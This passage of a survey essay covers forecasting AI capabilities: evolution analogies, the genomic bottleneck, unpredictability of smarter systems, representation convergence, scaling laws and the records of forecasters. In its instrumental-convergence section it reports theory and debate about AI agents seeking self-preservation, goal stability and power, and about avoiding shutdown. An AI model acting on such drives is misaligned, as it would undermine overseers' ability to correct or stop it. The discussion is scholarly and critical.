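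Soares cites as evidence that humans, using machines, far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, so a graph of the best performance by any species turns sharply upward after humans appear. He thinks this happens because a mind can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, much as it can learn the same arithmetic from counting apples or counting sheep. His argument doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

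Someone can accept that abilities can exceed an objective without accepting that they will do so suddenly. Soares mentions the objection that culture, not the brain, gave humans their advantage, but doesn't answer it in the post. That objection has since become the main point of dispute.

### What in AI corresponds to evolution

Soares compares training to natural selection. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, matches the two sides differently. Scott Alexander, a blogger, is answering people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. He points out that evolution couldn't put everything a person needs to know into the genome, such as the words of their native language, so it gave people brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what the senses will report next and correcting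 their errors. On this view, evolution corresponds to the AI companies, and a person's learning corresponds to the training of a network:

| | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favors survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| Learner | A brain whose learning rules come from the genome | A network whose learning rules come from engineers |
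| Data | What the senses report | Text |
| Objective | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result | A model of the world, and ordinary thinking | Probably also a model of the world |

Someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction or their next sensation, although both helped shape their brain. Alexander's example from AI is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on spiral curves in six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves, rather than only looking up how often a break follows the last token. A learner can therefore find a complicated method for meeting a very simple objective.

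The human side of the comparison is less certain than the AI side. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argue that explaining how people predict language requires more than probabilities estimated by machines. People also learn from pain, hunger and pleasure, which resemble the rewards in reinforcement learning more than next-token prediction. Alexander calls the match close but not exact. He also concedes that the popular analogy between reproduction and next-token prediction is slightly off, because it compares evolution's objective with the learner's.

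The difference in the data row matters most for limits on capability. People learn through their senses, which give them information about the world, including the effects of their own actions, while a model trained on text learns from what people wrote. So even if humans learn mainly by prediction, predicting text may not teach a model as much.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had used a similar mapping five years earlier to argue against the evolutionary precedent. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's learning to running that code, and an adult to the trained network. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and do roughly whatever people can.) In this mapping, evolution resembles the search for a learning algorithm, and in AI, people do nearly all of that search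 themselves.

Byrnes expects this to continue. An automated search is a good way to get a program that takes little compute to run but is too complicated for a person to write, such as an image classifier, which can run thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but its principles are simple enough for people to work out. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied wings and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of machines.

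Byrnes admits that GPT-3 is a partial exception. A trained language model can learn something new from its prompt, as Talkie did with Python. The procedure it uses to do this came from pretraining, not from an engineer, so to that extent pretraining produced a learner, as evolution did. Byrnes doesn't count this as a real counterexample, because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

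If training corresponds to a lifetime, as in his mapping, the relevant human comparison is how far one person can go beyond what their senses, drives and teachers supplied. Kepler went some way beyond Brahe's records, but nobody has built a spacecraft alone. The Moon landing is a better precedent for what many learners can achieve by building on one another's work than for what a single training run can.

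### What a genome can hold

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that training has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime of learning. If so, it doesn't correspond exactly to either one. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. They can't have learned these skills that quickly, so their genes must specify much of the necessary wiring. An artificial network usually starts with random parameters, so its training has to supply what an animal inherits. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

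But evolution has to pass everything it finds through what Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds at most six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Saying which neuron a connection leads to takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need

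$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A genome can specify every connection in a worm with 302 neurons. Doing the same for a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, so the genome can only give rules for growing the wiring.

Training adjusts each of a network's parameters directly rather than through a genome, and engineers can copy all of them into the next model. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes, about 85 times the capacity of the human genome.

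This weakens the argument from evolution. The genome had no room to store a solution to every problem, so evolution had to rely on general rules for wiring and learning, which turned out to work for building rockets too. A network with room for detailed solutions might never need general ones. Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful because it forces general rules. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so the human genome could presumably have been larger if that had been an advantage. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) study the bottleneck in artificial networks as a form of compression that loses some detail.

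However, language models also have a bottleneck. The larger Olmo 3 model can store less than a tenth of a bit per training token, far too little to memorize the text. A bottleneck doesn't seem strictly necessary, since Maltoni and Ferrara's small network learned to add even though it had enough parameters to memorize its training sums.

Zador also used biology to predict the order in which AI would gain abilities, but his prediction was poor. The basic plan of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He inferred that mouse-level intelligence was the hard part, and that human reasoning might be a small step beyond it. Language models have instead proved open conjectures in mathematics without first learning to build a nest or stalk prey.

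### Whether culture caused the human leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the best-known objection to Soares. He credits the human leap to cumulative culture, much as Henrich does. In other species, he says, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes accumulate.

He estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes

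$$2\times 20\times(3.15\times10^{7})\approx 1.26\times10^{9}$$

updates while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. These are rough guesses, but if they were too high by a factor of 100, culture would still be 1,000 times faster.

Pope thinks AI has no comparable reserve to release. Developers put nearly all their computation into one large model, which keeps what it learns, rather than training billions of small models, throwing them away and making one small change to the code. They do start from scratch with each new model, but this wastes relatively little computation. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest one.

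He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather useful new data. But he expects neither to cause as large a jump as culture did, and he sees no reason to predict a sudden gain in generality without a matching expansion of the training data.

Jan Kulveit thinks this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he points out that animals had many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which looks like a mechanism for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and the mechanism already existed, it is odd that no other species used it to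 do so.

Kulveit suggests that something else, such as fire, language or trade, may have changed first and made it worth learning more from others. He also imagines a world where repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that greatly helps whoever says it. Apes there could have had ample capacity to copy one another for millions of years, then advanced suddenly when one of them found the string. Nobody knows whether human history was more like this or more like Pope's account. This uncertainty is a serious problem for Pope, whose conclusion depends on knowing the mechanism. It doesn't help Soares much, since he would also need to know the mechanism to predict that AI will repeat it.

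The leap may not have been very sharp either. A commenter on Kulveit's post notes that humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and at first had only a modest advantage over other hominids. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, independently in six places. The bend in Soares's graph is real, but it came long after humans evolved the brains that made it possible.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Pope's two exceptions are in effect forms of culture. He compares an AI that improves AI training to people working out how to teach people, and an AI that gathers data for its successors to parents choosing what their children should learn. AI systems would also do this work faster than people, with many copies working in parallel.

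Kulveit's complaint about how language models learn raises another difficulty for Pope. If you explain something new to GPT-4, the explanation doesn't carry over to a new chat. Much of what a model works out during use is therefore lost, which is close to what Pope says happened to animals before culture. Developers might gain a lot by finding a way to keep it, though nobody has shown that the gain would be close to 100,000-fold.

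Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out too much. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he says that progress requires generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Pope discusses only the first. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or a proof checker, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

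When Byrnes wrote this, he thought publicly available models did little of the selecting and accumulating. AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but it has now proved several. Lean can check whether a finished proof is valid, but not which half-formed plan deserves more work. The system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in three days must have had some way to judge this. It is less clear how well such judgment works in fields where no checker ever confirms the answer. Byrnes expects AI to develop it there too, though probably over a longer period than a single training run.

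### What one species can establish

Mowshowitz rejects Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, people would take this as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so its actual, faster development must be slight evidence against steady progress. This is right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how similar evolution and AI training are, and they differ in what they pass on, who designs the learner and where the data come from.

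Evolution is much stronger evidence that a trained system's capabilities can go far beyond its training than that they are likely to, and most of the critics accept some version of the claim that it's possible. Byrnes says that evolution is fine as an existence proof for claims about learning in general. Humans show that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that does many others. They don't show that this is likely, because natural selection has favored reproduction in every species and only one has built spacecraft.

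The single example of humans also doesn't show how fast an AI system's capabilities would grow. The human leap took 300,000 years, 12,000 years or the few centuries since the scientific revolution, depending on where one starts counting, and there is no way to convert any of these figures into months of AI training. Humans also don't set an upper bound on capability, since nothing suggests that evolution had reached the best possible mind when people began to write.

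*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. The breeding analogy reflects that engineers choose the objective and can change it when they dislike the result, but it is no more informative than natural selection about how far a model's abilities can go.

### Which human limits carry over

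AI systems escape several limits that evolution left in the human brain, because they don't share its biology. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, attributes this point to optimists. A network doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and engineers can give it far more power than the brain's 20 watts, though the cost of energy still limits how much. A network's parameters are also stored in a file that doesn't age, whereas most of what a person learns over decades is lost when they die.

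The biggest difference may be that a trained AI can be copied. When Anthropic set about 950 Claude agents to work on DNA databases, each agent started with everything Claude had learned, whereas 950 biologists would each have needed years of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined billions of humanlike minds that run on a server and can merge what they learn. He expected this within a decade or two, but thought the models of 2025 still lacked abilities they would need to be widely useful in the economy.

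Training on human text brings other limits. A model that learns from people's writing also learns the misconceptions they share, and it has no examples of concepts that nobody has thought of. If there are truths humans cannot grasp, the text will lack those too. AlphaZero avoided these limits in chess by learning without human games, but it relied on exact rules instead.

Byrnes thinks the lack of new concepts is a serious limit. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that language models are good at using concepts from their pretraining data and bad at inventing and using concepts that weren't in it. He proposes a test in which researchers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the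 books. Nobody has run the test. The new encoding in the Unique Games proof suggests that a model can at least invent an unfamiliar mathematical object, but that model had been trained on the surrounding mathematics, which Byrnes's test would remove from the training data.

Byrnes makes this prediction because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. By contrast, someone who studies a textbook for a month changes their brain as they go, so a page that made no sense in the first week may be clear by the fourth. To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, and nothing in a higher layer can flow back to a lower one. This limits how many ideas it can build on top of one another. For example, it has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, and it has to fit both steps into those layers. The model can write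 notes to itself, but Byrnes says it has to make sense of them from scratch for the next token, just as it does with the textbook.

A commenter replies that notes do help, because they carry conclusions from the model's top layers back to the bottom ones. The model also keeps the internal values it has computed for earlier tokens, and these can work somewhat like changed parameters. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that suit its lower layers. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thinks that larger ones could learn to do it. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

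People in the industry have disagreed about how hard continual learning is to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026, the company Sakana published an approach that uses a second network to turn a document directly into changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't think this counts as real continual learning. Companies usually keep a language model's parameters fixed while running it, but not all trained systems work this way. AlphaGo Zero's parameters, for example, kept changing as it played.

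## What can be predicted about a system more capable than its predictor

An author cannot work out exactly what a more intelligent character would do without being that intelligent too. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, introduces this problem with an account by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." People face the same problem when they try to predict an AI system more capable than they are.

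### Predicting the result but not the moves

Arbital's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't predict its every move, but they knew that it would try to win.

Chess ratings show how predictable the result can be. In the Elo system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

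$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 points gives 0.997. Now suppose you know enough chess to guess half of the stronger player's moves. Your chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is about one in a trillion. With a larger rating gap, you can be more confident about the result, but you can't guess the moves any better. Arbital calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty".

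Assigning probabilities to each of a player's moves is not enough to predict who will win the game. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas the same surprise from Deep Blue probably means the move has an advantage you missed.

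Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can be confident of arriving. One commenter objects that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom of the machine. Another replies that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up. To predict the result of a chess game played by Kasparov or Deep Blue, you also need to know that the player is trying to win.

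This kind of prediction therefore requires knowing the player's goal and having evidence that the player can achieve it. Kasparov's goal comes from the rules of chess, and his record is evidence of his ability. Developers may not know what goal, if any, an AI system has acquired from training.

### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's point into an impossibility result. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. In his proof, he supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

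At most, this shows that a person can't predict all of the system's decisions. A particular decision may still be predictable. For example, if a chess program can capture a queen without losing anything in return, even a beginner can usually guess that it will. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play and to predictions made without a machine's help. Many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better.

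You could predict AlphaZero's moves by running a second copy of the program on a computer with the same inputs. A commenter on Arbital points out that pencil and paper would also work in principle. At one position per minute, though, reproducing one second of AlphaZero's search by hand would take nearly six weeks.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Chess is a counterexample, because someone who assigns equal probabilities to 20 legal moves has a surprise of $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, per move, whether the opponent is an average club player or Deep Blue.

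He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This would follow only if safety required knowing every step in advance. Nobody could have predicted the steps of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians could predict that any theorem Lean accepted would follow from the axioms, provided that Lean works correctly. A similar guarantee is much harder to find for a system that acts in the world.

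Yampolskiy quotes two replies to Vinge's view that the future after superintelligence is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought he could predict some things, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested predicting the future from the values of the system's builders, which assumes that they can give it the values they intend. The physicist Michael Nielsen made the safer suggestion of using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities.

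### How different artificial minds could be

People can often predict one another because they share a body plan, a set of emotions and an evolutionary history. An artificial system doesn't have to share any of these. The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in 1984 that no single boundary separates things with minds from things without them. He described a space of possible minds with many divisions, in which human minds are only one kind.

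In 2008 Yudkowsky supported a similar view by counting possible minds. A trillion bits can specify up to $2^{10^{12}}$ different designs, so a claim that every mind of this size has some feature, such as curiosity or a wish to survive, has an enormous number of chances to be false.

This is a good argument against claims about all possible minds, but we can infer little from it about the ones people will build. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits specify nothing useful, and developers don't choose among the useful ones at random. They train similar networks on similar data, much of it written by humans, and keep the networks that perform well. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems have the same limitation.

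### Goals that are useful for many purposes

You can predict that a friend on a long drive will stop for fuel, even if you don't know the destination. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would share certain drives for a similar reason, and Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom's list of these drives consists of preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. These help with a wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them.

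Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version in 2021. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If the four states are randomly assigned different rewards, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always gets the highest reward will stay on in three quarters of cases. If staying on gives access to 99 states, it will stay on in 99% of cases. The general theorem is, roughly, that if one option keeps more possibilities open than another, most ways of reassigning the rewards favor it.

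The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, and it counts goals without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them. Developers who reward a system for shutting down on request are trying to produce one of the exceptions. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires bias an agent toward particular choices but don't guarantee them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious existential risk.

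Knowing that an agent is biased toward power can still improve a forecast, but often by very little. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that power is useful for many goals but points out that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. For example, if one choice brings money and another brings allies, we can't tell which the agent will prefer just from its general tendency to seek power. Tarsney thinks this tendency is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

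### Do different networks represent the world alike?

Systems with different goals still have to deal with the same world, so they may come to represent it in similar ways. A network represents an image or text as a list of numbers, which places that item near some items and far from others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

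One way to compare two networks is to list each item's ten nearest neighbors in both and measure how much the lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. When vision models were given pictures and language models were given the captions, better language models also overlapped more with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect overlap. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pictures used.

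Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training tends to favor simple solutions. They also proved that, in an idealized world, some networks would learn to measure the similarity of two things by how often they occur together:

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

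If two things appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 4$. The result would be the same for pictures and text if each picture or description corresponded to exactly one event, but real captions leave out far too much for this to hold.

Later tests suggest that the agreement is mostly about broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model with a language model on much larger collections. With 15 million items to choose from, their agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model might choose another car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed fairly well on the large collections. Agreement between images and text also stayed stable when the number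 of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection. When the researchers ranked language models by reasoning tests, newer models didn't continue the trend toward greater agreement.

Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items have given less certain results. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this using the scores they got after shuffling the pairs of images and captions. With the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbors.

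*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also increasingly agree on which links connect the whole collection, but agree much less on the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so the agreement on links adds little to the earlier result. It also argues that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, so whether whole arrangements converge remains an open question.

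Models trained on the same kind of data can be much more alike. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text represented by both models. For one pair of models, 84% of the translations were closest to the correct text among about 8,000 candidates. This fell to 1% on medical records, which were unlike the text used to learn the translation, although translation between some other pairs still worked well.

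Models can agree without having found the truth. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, studied 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models had similar representations of familiar structures. Nearly all the models also had similar representations of structures very unlike their training data, but this was because those representations left out much of the information.

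A more capable model will therefore probably group familiar things much as current models do, but we can't predict from this what new things it will be able to do. Huh and colleagues also warn that some convergence may reflect researchers' preference for humanlike systems, and that systems built for a single purpose may not converge.

### Limits that apply to every system

People can sometimes rule out a result even when they can't foresee a system's strategy. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Mathematics and physics rule out some results for every system, however intelligent.

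Some problems are uncomputable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit already applies to today's systems, but it doesn't prevent a better system from solving more individual cases. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration finished settling the question for every two-symbol Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with five states.

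Other problems are computable but intractable, because the work grows too quickly with their size. Perfect play in chess on ever larger boards is a proven example. The ordinary board has roughly $5\times10^{44}$ legal positions, and checking each one once at Stockfish's 60 million positions per second would take more than $10^{29}$ years. Yet programs became far better than people without needing perfect play. Some supposed limits of this kind are only conjectures, and the two about 3SUM and shortest paths turned out to be false.

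In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow rapidly. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a simplified machine in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces, since $5^{12}$ is about 244 million. A system that measured the position to a thousandth of a millimeter could predict about six bounces, and even a perfect intelligence with atomic precision could predict only about twice as many. But a skilled player can keep the ball in play without predicting its whole path, by using the flippers to correct its course.

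Experiments can also take a fixed amount of time. To observe whether patients survive for five years after a treatment, doctors have to wait five years. A more capable system could still save a lot of time by choosing better treatments to test, because about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. In AI research, the experiments are often training runs, which can be shortened by using faster chips or more of them.

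The physical cost of computation is the easiest limit to compare with current technology. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least

$$E_{\min}=k_BT\ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per arithmetic operation at full speed, roughly 250 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, but even if it had to erase 1,000, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could reverse its steps might use less.

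We can't use these limits to predict how capable AI will be in five years. Physicists in 1910 knew that no aircraft could fly faster than light, but this didn't help anyone predict the speed of aircraft in 1950. Lack of money, electricity or training data could stop progress long before any of these limits does. To estimate how fast AI will improve, forecasters have to rely on trends in its measured performance.

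## How well forecasts of AI capabilities have done

People who use trends to forecast AI are usually predicting one of three things: how well a model will predict text, which tasks it will be able to do, or when AI will reach a milestone such as a gold medal in a mathematics competition. The trends have been very reliable for text prediction and less reliable for tasks. Some forecasts of milestone dates have been too early and others too late.

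### How prediction error falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training data or the computing power they used. Their simplest formula is

$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha_C}$$

where $C$ is the computing power, and $C_c$ and $\alpha_C$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Their exponent was about 0.05 when they divided the computing power well between size and data. At that rate, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

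Taken literally, this formula implies that enough computing power would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible because text has some entropy. Later researchers added a constant. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022):

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Researchers interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024). The other two terms make up the divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes one to the model's limited size and the other to limited data.

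Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, using natural logarithms for the loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $1.69+0.084+0.163$, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. The divergence, which is the loss above $E$, halves, but the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises only from about 14% to 16%.

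The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra computing power between model size and data. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's group tested their approach with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model after training with about the same computing power. Kaplan and colleagues were right that loss would keep falling smoothly, but their advice on how to lower the loss was poor.

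Later results have largely fit smooth scaling. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary language models still followed approximate power laws over the range tested.

The fitted constants are less certain. When Epoch AI researchers refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data in 2024, they estimated the entropy term (the loss of a perfect predictor) at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so estimates of how close a model is to perfect prediction are not very reliable. Nobody is sure why the curves have this shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to predict random walks through a random network of points. Neither the walks nor the network contained any power laws, but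 the models' loss still followed one, so the pattern can't come only from the statistics of language.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Nobody can tell from a fall in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.81, which new tasks a model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

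Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. Its chance of success is $p^{50}$:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
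| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

If a model's accuracy per step improves gradually from 90% to 99%, it can go from almost always failing a task with many steps to usually succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match with the right answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

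This is a good reason not to take a jump in scores as evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But forecasters still have to predict the jump, because it matters to anyone who needs all 50 steps done correctly. That requires a very accurate forecast of the accuracy per step, even though it changes smoothly. A forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per step when the true figure is 99% will predict a 36% success rate instead of 61%. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake.

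Later work hasn't fully settled the dispute. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with a continuous score. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test from much smaller models. But on a task that asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of its result, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. It now seems clear that many jumps disappear with a finer score, but whether all of them do is still open. It is also easier to find the right score after an ability has appeared than to choose it in advance.

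### Milestones that came early or late

In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 people about future risks and technologies. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

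| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, but four are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all four more likely. So the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

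The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the rule.

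Some mathematicians also expected hard problems to last longer than they did. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the ones he saw would resist AI for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 that month. Drawing a straight line through the first few scores would not have helped forecast later ones, because a percentage can't keep rising once it is close to 100.

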